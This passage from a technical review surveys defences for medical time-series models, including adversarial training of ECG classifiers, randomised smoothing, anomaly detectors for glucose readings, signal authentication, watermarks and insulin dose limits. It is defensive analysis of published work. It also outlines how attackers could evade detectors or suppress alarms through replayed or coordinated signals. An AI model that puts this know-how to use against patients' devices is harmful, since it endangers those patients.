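At the smallest PGD budget on the PhysioNet data, the gain was 11.7 points and the break-even share was about 4 percent. On CPSC2018 the gain was only 7.4 points, so three quarters of all recordings would have to be attacked before the trained ensemble made fewer errors overall. (The paper lists identical CPSC2018 results for this ensemble under PGD and SAP, so one set may be a copying error.) The formula treats all errors as equally harmful. A payer worried about a few very expensive frauds might accept more errors overall to prevent them.

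Models are also less protected against perturbations larger than the budget used in training. Chen and colleagues trained CASLCNet on MIT-BIH with a budget of 0.1, and its accuracy under PGD fell from 85 percent at 0.1 to 53 percent at 0.2.

### Which attack to train on

In December 2025, Jia and Liao compared adversarial training on PTB-XL using PGD noise, the large, smooth waveform of their own attack, SCAR, and a mixture of the two. The undefended model's robustness score against PGD was 4.1 percent.

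| Training examples | Clean accuracy (%) | Reported robustness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | Shown only as a bar in a chart | 90.2 against SCAR |
| SCAR | Shown only as a bar in a chart | 2.98 against noise |
| Mixture | 71.2 | 90.2, attack not named |

Jia and Liao write that the mixture "recovers" clean accuracy, which implies that PGD training alone scored below 71.2 percent.

The 90.2 percent is probably the share of recordings whose label stayed the same under attack, which would put the mixture's robust accuracy between 61 and 71 percent. The figure cannot be robust accuracy as defined earlier, because a model with a clean accuracy of 71.2 percent cannot be right more often than that under attack. The paper also gives 90.2 percent as the share of SCAR's successes that the model labelled as heart attacks. The same figure appears three times, so there may be a mistake.

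The direction of the result is plausible because PGD can produce a different perturbation for every recording, whereas training on SCAR mostly teaches a model to ignore one family of slow waveforms. Training on SCAR also did not improve resistance to noise. How well PGD training protects against SCAR is less certain. Jia and Liao do not say whether they computed a new SCAR waveform against the defended model. If they reused the old one, part of the 90.2 percent may reflect poor transfer, since the old waveform failed on 69 percent of recordings when used against an undefended network of a different design.

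### Distillation and penalties on the gradient

Several defences that need less computation are meant to make the model less sensitive without generating adversarial examples. In defensive distillation, a developer trains one network, then trains a second on the first one's probabilities instead of the original labels. A recording might be labelled "70 percent normal, 25 percent other rhythm", which makes the second network less likely to produce extreme probabilities. Jacobian regularisation penalises large gradients. Noise-to-signal ratio (NSR) regularisation penalises changes in the model's scores relative to the size of the scores.

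Shao and colleagues tested all of these against SAP, using examples made first on an undefended network and then on the defended network itself. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Defence | Attack made on the undefended network | Attack made on the defended network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 76.8 | 42.2 |
| Defensive distillation | 76.8 | 50.8 |
| NSR regularisation | 83.6 | 73.4 |
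| Adversarial training | 85.5 | 80.4 |
| Adversarial distillation | 86.3 | 82.7 |

An earlier study had found that Jacobian regularisation helped against both PGD and SAP. In Shao and colleagues' tests, that benefit vanished once the attack targeted the defended network, and distillation lost most of its benefit too. Distillation as originally designed divides the network's scores by a "temperature" before converting them to probabilities, and a high temperature shrinks the gradients that an attacker follows. Shao and colleagues apparently left the temperature at 1, where the division has no effect. A higher temperature might have improved the score by hiding the gradient, but an attacker who knows about the distillation can work around that.

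Adversarial distillation, Shao and colleagues' own method, adds SAP examples to the training of both networks. It beats adversarial training by 2.3 points, or about two dozen test recordings, but requires twice the training. The reported drops imply that clean accuracy was 86 to 87 percent with every method, so none of them lowered it much on this dataset. All of these figures are probably too high, because the researchers duplicated the atrial fibrillation and noise recordings before dividing the data, so copies of the same recording could land in both the training and test sets.

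### Limiting how fast the output can change

A model's Lipschitz constant $K$ is a ceiling on how fast its output can change:

$$|z(x+\delta) - z(x)| \le K\,\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$$

For the original toy model, $K$ is the sum of the absolute weights, $8+1+4=13$. Its score on the normal beat is 0.4 below the boundary, which proves that no perturbation smaller than $0.4/13 \approx 0.031$ mV can change the answer. This agrees with the first PGD step in the earlier example, which moved every sample by 0.03 mV and fell just short of the boundary.

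The last layers of CASLCNet have a Lipschitz constant of 1 by design, because each unit outputs only the largest gap between its inputs and its stored values. For example, if no input to these layers changes by more than 0.05, no output can change by more than 0.05 either. But the ordinary convolutional layers before them have no such limit and can magnify a small change in the ECG, so the network as a whole has no guarantee of robustness.

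Channel suppression is meant to deal with those earlier layers. A small auxiliary classifier learns which internal features (channels) matter for each class, and the network turns down the rest. During training, the auxiliary classifier uses the correct label to choose the channel weights, but in use it has to rely on its own prediction, which an attack may also change.

When all models were adversarially trained on MIT-BIH, a plain residual network scored 68.8 under PGD on the paper's combined measure of clean and robust accuracy. Adding only suppression raised the score to 83.0, adding only the special last layers raised it to 85.7, and adding both raised it to 91.0. Without adversarial training, the full design scored 53 and the plain network scored 57. The architecture seems to make adversarial training more effective, but it is not a substitute for it. No independent team appears to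 have retested CASLCNet.

### Ensembles that use different features

Averaging several networks helps little if they all have the same weakness. Wiedeman and Wang push them apart in two ways. In decorrelation, they measure how well a linear regression can predict one network's internal features from another's:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $SS_{\text{res}}$ is the squared error left after the regression and $SS_{\text{total}}$ is the total variation in the features. The training loss penalises a high $R^2$, so each new network has to find different features. The second method, Fourier partitioning, filters the ECG so that each network receives different frequencies.

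Decorrelation added about 10 minutes to the nearly six hours that each network took to train, and partitioning added no noticeable time. Using both together did not reduce accuracy on unperturbed signals in either dataset.

The combined ensemble was no more accurate under attack than an ordinary one. At the smallest PGD budget on CPSC2018, it was right 24.4 percent of the time and the ordinary ensemble 33.0 percent. Its confidence was a better guide to whether it was right, because networks with different features disagree more on an attacked signal. Wiedeman and Wang scored each ensemble on how often it was either right and confident or wrong and unsure, averaged over confidence thresholds. At a budget of 50 on the PhysioNet data, the combined ensemble scored 67.7 percent and the ordinary one 17.5 percent, although the combined ensemble's accuracy was below 6 percent. This improvement is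 of little use unless a clinician reads the uncertain recordings. A tester would also need to try an attack designed to cause confident errors. There appears to be no later independent test of this method either.

### Physiological structure inside the model

CPR, which Jia and Liao published in December 2025, is designed to make a classifier depend on the parts of the trace that cardiologists use. A mask marks the P wave, QRS complex and T wave. One encoder is trained to summarise the signal inside the mask, and another to summarise the background. During training, the program swaps backgrounds between recordings and requires the first summary to stay the same. It also penalises any difference between the summaries of each clean ECG and a copy altered with a single-step attack, which is a light form of adversarial training.

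The comparison on PTB-XL gives F1 scores:

| Method | Clean | Under SAP |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| Median smoothing of the signal | 0.796 | 0.541 |
| CardioDefense, a denoiser from 2021 | 0.801 | 0.384 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 |
| CPR | 0.793 | 0.632 |
| Adversarial training on SAP | 0.795 | 0.712 |

Adversarial training was clearly the most effective defence and barely reduced performance on clean signals. Jia and Liao call it an "oracle" because it trained on the same kind of attack used in the test. They object to how much computation it needs but give no training times. CardioDefense did worse than no defence, which they attribute to denoisers preserving smooth perturbations.

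The physiological mask may contribute less to CPR's robustness than the name suggests. An ordinary network with only the mask added scored 0.533 under attack, the same as with no defence. A version that separated the two summaries more simply scored 0.608, close to full CPR's 0.613 in that experiment. CPR kept some of its advantage on ECGs from another source, the Chapman-Shaoxing database, where it scored 0.437 under attack, compared with 0.392 for the undefended model.

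### Randomised smoothing

Unlike the methods so far, randomised smoothing can prove that a prediction will stay the same under every perturbation within a budget, and it works with any classifier. The program makes many copies of a signal, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. A small perturbation shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change the label of only a limited share of them.

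Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the winning label cannot change for any perturbation with $\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < R$, where

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here $p_A$ is a lower limit on the winning label's share of the votes, $p_B$ is an upper limit on the runner-up's share, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.1$ mV, $p_A = 0.95$ and $p_B = 0.05$, the radius is $0.1 \times 1.645 \approx 0.16$ mV.

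That radius limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so small changes to every sample of a long signal can exceed it. Altering each of 9,000 samples by 0.01 mV, the limit in Han and colleagues' attack, gives a total of $0.01 \times \sqrt{9000} \approx 0.95$ mV. The certificate in the example covers at most 0.0017 mV per sample if the change is spread evenly. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies received the same label, covering 0.95 mV would require noise of about 0.25 mV, which is taller than a P wave. A network could recover some of what the noise hides by averaging over neighbouring samples and beats, but a useful certificate for a whole ECG looks difficult to achieve.

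Smoothing is also slow. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per certificate, which took 15 seconds for a small image and 110 seconds for a large one on 2019 hardware. Predictions need far fewer copies. With 100, each took 0.15 seconds, though the method declined to answer for 12 percent of images. Jia and Liao consider smoothing too slow for real-time monitoring but give no timing for ECGs. A fraction of a second's delay would hardly matter for a hospital ECG that a doctor reads later, and a developer can compute the slower certificates during testing.

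Later results for smoothing on time series have been modest. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, tested it on six datasets, none of them ECGs. On the most fragile, a set of chlorine sensor readings, accuracy fell from 82 to 55 percent as they raised the smoothing noise from 0.1 to 1.6. At a noise level of 0.4, smoothing cut the success rate of the weakest PGD attack from 98 to 55 percent, but the strongest still succeeded 96 percent of the time. Their improved version, which hides random parts of the signal and averages the results, lowered those two rates to 24 and 84 percent.

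### Perturbing uncertain cases to save data

Adversarial training also has uses besides defending against attacks. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* used it to train a model that detects a weakly pumping left ventricle, with the aim of helping hospitals that have few ECGs from children with heart disease. At each iteration, the researchers perturbed only the 30 percent of training ECGs about which the model was least certain, using an autoencoder to keep the altered signals realistic.

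The researchers then trained on a tenth of a collection of 124,265 ECGs. The hardest group was patients with pacemakers, whose ECGs mostly show the device's pacing. For severe weakness in this group, perturbing the uncertain ECGs raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.67, close to the 0.69 of an ordinary model trained on all the data. Perturbing every ECG gave 0.65. The confidence intervals come from resampling, so they may not reflect how much the results depend on which tenth the researchers drew.

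The researchers report no attack on the finished model, so their result is of little use for judging security. They wanted better average performance on unaltered ECGs from new patients. A security test measures performance on the worst signal an attacker can construct, and the attacker can start from a recording on which the model is confident. The word "robust" in the paper's title is therefore not evidence that the method works as a defence against attack.

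### Glucose: rules in the loss

The best-developed training defence for glucose protects a safety monitor, a model that checks each command to an insulin pump and flags the unsafe ones. Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh (2022), in *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, wrote 12 medical rules for such monitors. One rule, for example, says that any command other than stopping insulin is unsafe when glucose is below 70 mg/dL. They added the rules to the training loss:

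$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{ordinary}} + w\,\big|\,\hat{y} - I(\text{any rule flags the command})\,\big|$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the monitor's output, $I$ is 1 if a rule flags the command and 0 otherwise, and $w$ sets how much the rules count. The rules depend on broad conditions, such as whether glucose is above target and rising, which a tiny change to a reading seldom alters.

Zhou and colleagues tested the monitors on 20 simulated patient profiles with two dosing algorithms. They measured robustness error, the share of predictions that change when the input is perturbed. The rules reduced this error by up to 54.2 percent on average under FGSM and by up to 22.2 percent under random noise. A 54.2 percent reduction would lower an error of 20 percent to about 9 percent.

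On clean data, F1 scores rose for the simpler networks, from 0.89 to 0.91 in one simulator and from 0.71 to 0.82 in the other, but fell for the LSTM monitors, from 0.93 to 0.86 and from 0.95 to 0.90. FGSM is a weak test of robustness, and Zhou and colleagues did not use the stronger PGD attack. The rules also cannot protect against false readings that are plausible but far from the true value. If the true glucose is 60 and the monitor receives a steady 110, the rule for low glucose never applies.

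Very little work has been done on training glucose forecasters themselves to resist perturbations. No preprint on an adversarially trained glucose forecaster seems to have appeared by December 2026, although a medical journal may have published such a study. Elnawawy and colleagues put a separate anomaly detector in front of the forecaster in 2025, and ROAST also relied on detectors in 2026. Zhang and colleagues left adversarial training of time-series foundation models to future work. The closest work is Galib and Bashyal's 2023 study of seven general time-series models, *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models through Adversarial Attack*. They found that two recurrent designs, the LSTM and the GRU, recovered best with a defence, and that PGD was the hardest attack to recover from.

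The toy forecaster suggests what adversarial training would do. Its rule, $f = 7g_n - 6g_{n-1}$, extends the slope of the last five minutes. If an attacker can move each reading by 15 mg/dL, the forecast can move by $15 \times (7+6) = 195$ mg/dL. Extending the slope of the last 15 minutes instead gives $f = 3g_n - 2g_{n-3}$ and cuts the largest shift to 75 mg/dL. Both rules handle a steady fall equally well, but they differ when a fall has just begun. If glucose has been flat at 120 and has just dropped to 110, the first rule forecasts 50 and triggers the alarm, while the second forecasts 90 and does not. If the fall continues at that rate, the more robust forecaster warns later. A developer should therefore measure how such training affects performance on clean data by counting missed or late warnings of hypoglycemia, since the average error may barely change.

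Randomised smoothing may suit glucose better than ECGs because the signal is so short. Altering 24 readings by 15 mg/dL each produces a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of only 73 mg/dL. In the best case, adding noise of about 19 mg/dL would be enough to certify a low-glucose classifier against a perturbation of that size, and a device that receives a reading every five minutes has time for the extra computation. According to Dong and colleagues, two teams applied smoothing to general forecasting in 2022 and 2023, so there is earlier work to build on.

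### Choosing a method

The table is meant for developers who measure the loss of clean accuracy on their own data before choosing a method, because published losses for adversarial training alone range from half a point to 22 points.

| Attacker or need | Computing budget | Tolerable loss of clean accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the ECG model and makes small changes | About 12 times ordinary training | Under 1 point on single-lead data, possibly over 20 on 12-lead data | Adversarial training on PGD and SAP, mixed with clean recordings |
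| The same attacker, when a small extra gain matters | About 24 times ordinary training | As above | Adversarial distillation |
| Has only a substitute for the ECG model | Too small for adversarial training | Close to none | NSR regularisation |
| Knows the ECG model, but clinicians read uncertain cases | Several networks, with little extra training for each | None | Decorrelated ensemble with Fourier partitioning |
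| A customer or regulator wants a proof | About 100 runs per prediction and 100,000 per certificate | Grows with the noise | Randomised smoothing, for short signals or very small budgets |
| Adds large waveforms that imitate disease | Any | Not worth paying until cardiologists have checked the examples | Verify where the recording came from |
| Makes small changes to an insulin safety monitor's inputs | Close to ordinary training | Up to 0.07 in F1, with a gain for some networks | Medical rules in the loss |
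| Makes small changes to a glucose forecaster's inputs | About 12 times ordinary training, with a similar recipe | Unknown; count missed and late low-glucose warnings | Adversarial training, as an experiment only |

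## Detecting tampered signals and limiting the harm

An anomaly detector checks each reading before it reaches the main model and flags those that look abnormal. The main model stays the same, so it keeps its accuracy on untampered signals, which adversarial training can reduce. However, a glucose monitor takes 288 readings a day, and even a good detector can raise far more false alarms than true ones.

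### Scores and thresholds

A detector gives higher scores to readings that look less normal. A nearest-neighbour detector uses the distance to normal examples as the score. Suppose it describes each glucose reading by its value and its change over five minutes, and the closest normal example is 110 mg/dL after a rise of 2. A reading of 112 after a rise of 3 is 2.2 away from that example, while a reading of 112 after a rise of 45 is 43 away, although 112 is an ordinary value. An autoencoder compresses a stretch of signal and rebuilds it. The score is the error in the rebuilt version, which tends to be larger for patterns missing from the training data.

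The detector raises a flag when the score passes a threshold. Developers usually set the threshold so that the detector flags a tolerable share, such as 5 percent, of normal data kept out of training. That share can differ on new patients. On IoMT-SecAlarmBench, a benchmark of tampered ECG and pulse recordings, Ugwuabonyi and Perkins aimed for a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, and their six learned detectors flagged between 5.0 and 10.6 percent of normal test windows. Choosing the threshold with the best F1 score was much less reliable. With that method, one detector's false-alarm rate averaged 60 percent, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, across five training runs that differed only in their random seed.

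Some detectors add up small discrepancies over time. *KnowSafe*, a safety system for insulin pumps, includes a test of one that predicts each reading $\hat{x}_t$ from earlier data and keeps a running total:

$$S_t = \max\big(0,\ S_{t-1} + |x_t - \hat{x}_t| - b\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the actual reading and $b$ is an allowance for ordinary error. With an allowance of 5 mg/dL and a threshold of 40, a reading 50 above its prediction adds 45 and raises a flag at once. Readings that are each 15 above their predictions add 10 at a time, so the fifth raises the flag. Errors of 5 or less never increase the total. If the predictions use recent readings that the attacker has already altered, a constant offset increases the prediction error only when it begins, because later predictions include it.

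An attacker who knows the detector's threshold can stay below it by making large changes briefly or small changes for a long time. In the *KnowSafe* simulations, neither approach drove glucose to dangerous levels. The detector was still useful because avoiding it limited what the attacker could do. However, the simulations used conventional dosing algorithms, whereas the reinforcement learning controller that Chang and colleagues attacked was vulnerable to very small changes.

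### Why most flags are false

Suppose a detector has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and a recall of 71 percent, and an attacker alters one reading a day. The other 287 readings produce about 14 false alarms, while the altered one produces 0.71 true flags on average. Only about 1 flag in 20 is real. In general,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{ra}{ra + f(1-a)}$$

where $r$ is the recall, $f$ is the false-alarm rate and $a$ is the share of readings that are attacked. If the attacker alters one reading a month, about 1 flag in 600 is real. For half of the flags to be real with one attacked reading a day, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.25 percent without any loss of recall.

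The same detector has much higher precision during a sustained attack. If the attacker alters 24 readings in a day, 56 percent of that day's flags are real. Precision in a published test therefore depends heavily on how many attacks the researchers included. In the main IoMT-SecAlarmBench test, 54 percent of the windows are attacked, so a detector that flagged everything would have a precision of 54 percent. Recall and the false-alarm rate transfer to other settings more reliably than precision does, and a reader can use them to recalculate precision for a realistic number of attacks.

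### ROAST: choosing whose data to learn from

The 71 percent in this example is roughly the average recall that Elnawawy and colleagues report for ROAST, their 2026 method for training anomaly detectors. It is based on the observation that patients differ in how easily an attack blends in. One OhioT1DM patient often has glucose above 130 mg/dL with no attack, so a detector that has learned from everyone's data may accept a false 150. For a patient whose glucose is nearly always in the normal range, the same false reading stands out. ROAST therefore trains the detector only on patients whose data make attacks easier to recognise, in six steps:

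1. Simulate an attack on every patient's data.
2. Score each altered reading by the square of its change, multiplied by a weight.
3. Put each patient's scores in time order to form a risk profile.
4. Sort the profiles into two groups by shape, and label the group with the lower typical score "less vulnerable".
5. Keep only that group's data for training the detector.
6. Add adversarial examples made from the same patients, so that the detector doesn't learn too narrow a picture of normal data.

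In OhioT1DM, three of the 12 patients are in the less vulnerable group. The weight is the same for every patient, so the grouping depends only on how far the attack moved the readings and when. Even so, at least two of the three were also among the patients whose forecasts the attack distorted least often.

Elnawawy and colleagues compared ROAST with training on everyone's unaltered data, using OhioT1DM and two sets of intensive care records. Under the black-box attack URET, ROAST raised recall by an average of 16.2 percent in relative terms, so a recall of 60 percent would become about 70 percent. Most of that average gain came from one result, in which the recall of a one-class support vector machine (SVM), a detector that draws a boundary around normal data, rose 89.8 percent on one of the intensive care datasets. The average gain over the other eight combinations of detector and dataset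 was about 7 percent.

Under the white-box attack FGSM, the average gain was only 3.93 percent. The nearest-neighbour detector gained the most recall, 9.9 percent, but its precision fell from 0.60 to 0.39, so most of its flags were false alarms. Against PGD, the strongest standard attack, ROAST's choice of patients did not help. Its average recall was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for training on all the patients with adversarial examples added.

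The 2025 version of the method, in *Learning from the Good Ones*, did not add adversarial examples to the training data. Elnawawy and colleagues found that choosing the less vulnerable patients raised recall on OhioT1DM by 27.5 percent for the nearest-neighbour detector and 16.8 percent for the one-class SVM. The nearest-neighbour gain in ROAST is almost the same, at 27.8 percent, so the added examples may contribute little to that detector's recall. The two versions also score risk differently but select the same three patients, which suggests that the selection does not depend much on the formula. Groups of three chosen at random gave lower recall in the 2026 tests, but the researchers averaged over only ten draws from 220 possible groups.

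ROAST also shortens training, but on OhioT1DM it saves at most 22 minutes per training run, while simulating the attack on all 12 patients takes about five hours.

### What the ROAST tests leave out

The attacks in these tests ignore the detector. An attacker who knew about it could search for readings that mislead the forecaster and also look normal:

$$\max_{\delta}\ f(g+\delta) - \lambda\, s(g+\delta)$$

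where $f$ is the forecast, $g$ is the true readings, $\delta$ is the change, $s$ is the detector's score and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge that such an attack could reduce recall, especially for detectors with usable gradients, and leave it to future work. Until someone runs that test, the recall figures apply only to an attacker who is unaware of the detector.

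The thresholds are also unsuitable for daily use. Elnawawy and colleagues set them at or near the median training score, because half of ROAST's training examples are attacked. If the half above the threshold contains 71 percent of the attacked examples, it must also contain 29 percent of the clean ones. At that rate, a person wearing a CGM would get about 84 false alarms a day. The comparison detectors use the same median setting but were trained only on clean data, so they flag about half of their training data. A fairer test would set every detector to the same low false-alarm rate and then compare recall.

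ROAST may also cause more false alarms for the patients whose data it discards, because a detector trained on people with steady glucose may flag other people's real highs and lows as attacks. Elnawawy and colleagues suggest this is why the nearest-neighbour detector lost precision on OhioT1DM. Someone with poorly controlled diabetes would then get the most false alarms, often when the reading matters most. The detector did not miss more of the attacks on the discarded patients, whose average recall rose from 0.65 to 0.71. A tester should report false alarms as well as recall separately for each group.

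### Replayed signals and missed alarms

A detector can only find an attack that leaves some trace in the signal. *DSTAN-Med* (2026), for example, describes a detector that includes a filter for physiologically implausible readings. The filter can catch a heart rate of 400 beats per minute, but not a replayed heartbeat, which is plausible because it was recorded from a real heart.

On IoMT-SecAlarmBench, with thresholds set for 10 percent false alarms, the six learned detectors caught 89 to 98 percent of sustained attacks that pushed the pulse signal outside its plausible range. They caught 38 to 68 percent of sustained attacks that stayed within that range, and none caught more than 20.2 percent of replays.

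The table gives results for the attacks that were hardest to detect. The detection score is approximately how often an attacked window looked more abnormal than the clean window it came from, so 0.5 is chance. The last column applies to a monitor that sounds an alarm only when the ECG and the pulse show the same dangerous rhythm.

| Attack | Detection score, six detectors | Alarms lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
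| Replay of the pulse signal only | 0.49 to 0.55 | 38 |
| Replay of the same earlier segment in both signals | 0.50 to 0.55 | 48 |
| Coordinated change of heart rate in both signals | 0.49 to 0.54 | 24 |

For the coordinated change, Ugwuabonyi and Perkins stretched or compressed four seconds of both signals by the same factor, between 5 and 35 percent. The two signals still agreed, so comparing them revealed almost nothing. Comparing them helped little even when the attacker replayed only the pulse. A purpose-built check for a pulse within 80 to 600 milliseconds of each heartbeat on the ECG scored only 0.56, because natural variation over ten seconds was too large for a two-second replay to stand out.

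Very short spikes were also hard to detect, but they did much less harm. They suppressed only 2 to 17 percent of the monitor's alarms, because one extra or missing beat rarely changes a decision based on 5 or 17 beats in a row. A developer who ranked attacks only by how often they evade detection would put too much effort into spikes.

Requiring both signals to agree before sounding an alarm cut alarms in normal windows from 15 to 3.7 percent. But it also meant that either sensor could block an alarm, so an attacker who controlled only the pulse sensor could suppress one that the ECG alone would have raised. Even without an attack, the monitor detected only 65 percent of stopped hearts, compared with 88 percent for the ECG alone. A monitor that sounded when either signal looked dangerous would fix the blocking problem, but it would sound in at least 15 percent of normal windows.

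### Real emergencies that look like attacks

Staff also need to know why a signal looks abnormal so that they can treat a patient in danger or reattach a loose sensor. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins trained a classifier to distinguish attacks, faults and genuine medical events. It recognised attacks very well, with an F1 score of 0.97, but of 92 windows of genuine events, it labelled 71 as attacks, 19 as faults and only two correctly. A hospital that silenced every alarm the classifier attributed to an attack would silence the alarms for 77 percent of these genuine events.

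Part of the problem is the training data, which contain far more attacks than events, the reverse of what a hospital would see. Taking more overlapping windows from the same events raised the F1 score for events from zero to only 0.22 to 0.27, so a shortage of examples does not seem to fully explain the problem. Some of the simulated attacks were also designed to resemble faults.

Ugwuabonyi and Perkins did not tune their detectors, and they attribute the failure on replays to the limits of current general-purpose detectors, not of detection itself. A detector that stored several minutes of signal might notice an exact repeat, but an attacker could add a little noise to the copy or use another patient's recording. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins conclude that detecting coordinated attacks probably requires evidence from outside the waveform, such as the device's identity, cryptographic checks or network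 traffic.

Insulin records can also help reveal tampering, because they can be compared with the glucose readings that follow. In *Personalized insulin dose manipulation attack and its detection using interval-based temporal patterns*, Levy-Loboda, Sheetrit and colleagues (2022) looked for sequences of events in 225,780 pump and CGM records from 13 adults and 34 children. They simulated the attacks, using a model to predict how each patient's glucose would respond to the false doses. Overdoses were considerably easier to detect than underdoses, and attacks on children were harder to detect than attacks on adults.

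Levy-Loboda and colleagues also compared detectors trained on one patient, on one age group and on everyone. Separate models for adults and children were best at finding overdoses, and a model trained on everyone was best at finding underdoses. ROAST instead learns from a few patients with steady glucose, though it was tested against different attacks. Methods that rely on the body's response also detect tampering late, after the patient has already received the insulin.

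### Authenticated links

Authentication checks where a reading came from, rather than whether it looks normal. The sensor and the receiver share a secret key. The sensor uses the key to calculate a short code from each reading and a message counter, and the receiver repeats the calculation. The codes don't match if someone has changed the reading, and the counter is out of date if someone has replayed an old message. Making a false reading look plausible therefore doesn't help an attacker who lacks the key. A change of 1 mg/dL fails the check just as a change of 200 mg/dL does, and the check almost never rejects a genuine message.

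The component that calculates the dose should verify the sensor's authentication code. In the 2026 test rig, the attack used a phone app to overwrite the sensor's readings. Checking a reading on the phone doesn't help if software on the same phone changes it afterwards. Authentication also can't help if the false value enters before the code is calculated, as when someone adds a voltage at an ECG electrode or a sensor is faulty.

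For stored ECGs, the recorder could attach a digital signature, which anyone can verify but only the recorder can create. This would reveal a clinic employee's changes to the file, even if every sample moved by only 0.01 mV. But filtering, resampling or converting the file also breaks the signature, so a hospital would have to keep the signed original and give the model either that file or a copy made from it by trusted software.

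### Watermarks

A watermark is a message hidden in the signal itself, so it can survive processing that would break a signature. In *ECGGuard*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one network to hide 16 bits in each 2.84-second stretch of a single-lead ECG and another to read them. The second network recovered the whole message from 99.95 percent of undamaged segments and from more than 96 percent after time shifts or the loss of a tenth of the data. For patients whose ECGs neither network had seen, it recovered 99.13 percent.

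These results concern accidental damage. Chen and colleagues put deliberate forgery and removal outside the scope of their work, and because ECGGuard uses no secret key, a forger with the software could write a valid message into a false ECG. A watermark that survives smoothing and added noise will probably also survive a small adversarial perturbation. A readable message can therefore link an ECG to a patient or device, but it does not show that the ECG is unaltered.

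Adding a digital signature to the message would expose a forgery, though an attacker could still remove the watermark. A common type of signature is also too long for short recordings. It has 512 bits, which would take 32 segments, or about a minute and a half of ECG, while a ten-second hospital recording has room for only 48 bits.

The watermark is itself a large perturbation, with a typical amplitude about 28 percent of the ECG's. For an ECG with a typical amplitude of 0.2 mV, that is about 0.06 mV, several times the limit in Han and colleagues' attack. An early version cut a classifier's sensitivity to abnormal ventricular beats from 84.9 to 49.9 percent. Chen and colleagues then penalised changes to that classifier's output when training the watermark, which reduced the drop to 1.6 percentage points. But most of the test segments had also been in the watermark's training data. The drop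 was 12.2 points for new patients and averaged 10.3 points for classifiers not used in the training. On ECGs from another database, sensitivity fell from 67 to 17 percent.

A fainter watermark looks more promising. At about 6 percent of the ECG's amplitude, its message was still readable in 98 percent of segments, and the original classifier lost no sensitivity to ventricular beats. A hospital would still need to test the watermark with its own classifier, because it could cause more errors than the attacks it is meant to expose.

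### Limiting the dose

A dose limit works even if the attack goes undetected. *GlucOS*, an insulin delivery system, runs two dosing algorithms side by side, a neural network that anticipates meals and a simple controller that uses only current glucose and the insulin still active in the body. Over several hours, any correct algorithm should deliver about the same total, because the body needs a certain amount of insulin for the food eaten. The system therefore lets the network's total exceed the simple controller's by at most three hours' worth of background insulin, the steady supply a person needs between meals.

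For someone who needs 1 unit of insulin an hour, the system blocks any further excess once the network has delivered 3 units more than the simple controller would have over the past three hours. If the extra insulin was a mistake, the body's continuous glucose production can offset it over the next three hours, though the patient's glucose may still go too low in the meantime.

*GlucOS* tested this limit on 21 simulated patients with an algorithm that tried to give ten times the insulin needed. Without the limit, every patient's glucose stayed below 70 mg/dL throughout. With it, patients spent an average of 78.2 percent of the time between 70 and 180 mg/dL, compared with 88.4 percent under correct dosing. The American Diabetes Association recommends at least 70 percent. When the network was working normally, the limit reduced time in range by only 0.6 percentage points for adults and 2.9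 for adolescents, the most affected group.

Time in range does not separate highs from lows, so there could have been a good deal of hypoglycemia even with a result of 78.2 percent. The researchers aimed to limit the time glucose spent below 70 to less than 4 percent. They also chose an extreme attack because it would do the most damage. A subtler algorithm could stay within its 3-unit limit but deliver the dose at a bad moment, such as just before exercise.

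### What GlucOS excludes

GlucOS assumes that the CGM readings are genuine. Its designers treat tampered sensors as a separate problem, although false readings are the main attack on glucose models in the research so far. Both algorithms use the same readings. If true glucose is 100 but the sensor reports 250, the correction formula used earlier, with a target of 110 and a correction factor of 50, gives a dose of 2.8 units even without a neural network. A simple controller would make a similar mistake, and the limit would rise as well.

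The design should still help against small perturbations that exploit the network. In the earlier toy case, one false reading led to a dose 2.4 units larger with the forecaster than with the reading alone. A 3-unit limit would allow those extra units once but block most of a second such increase. The limit thus restricts what an attacker gains by fooling the network, but authentication is still necessary to stop plainly false readings.

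GlucOS also checks changes in glucose against the changes it predicts. If glucose falls faster than expected by 30 mg/dL or more per hour, the pump stops delivering insulin, and after two hours it hands control to the patient. During 90 days of use by one person, with no known attack, this condition was met 9 percent of the time. In the one week that the researchers reviewed in detail, exercise had caused every episode of half an hour or longer. That rate would be intolerable for an alarm, but here the response is a brief pause in insulin, and the longest lasted 65 minutes. However, a false reading that stays high would hide the fall that this check is meant to detect.

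The system also checks that the commands reaching the pump match the doses it ordered. To test this safely, the researchers attached a pump to a stuffed animal and altered the software controlling the pump to add, drop or change commands, and the check caught every change.

### Correcting the commands

*KnowSafe* is designed to keep treatment going during an attack on the dosing algorithm. It predicts glucose up to two hours ahead. If the prediction enters a dangerous range, it plans a safe path back and replaces the pump's commands with ones that should keep glucose on that path. It prevented harm in 92.8 percent of 6,545 simulations in which an attack or fault would otherwise have pushed glucose out of range. A system that used only medical rules prevented harm in 50.9 percent. False alarms occurred in 5.4 percent of the harmless simulations, or about one in every 18 or 19 simulated nights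 of 12.5 hours each, and created no new hazards.

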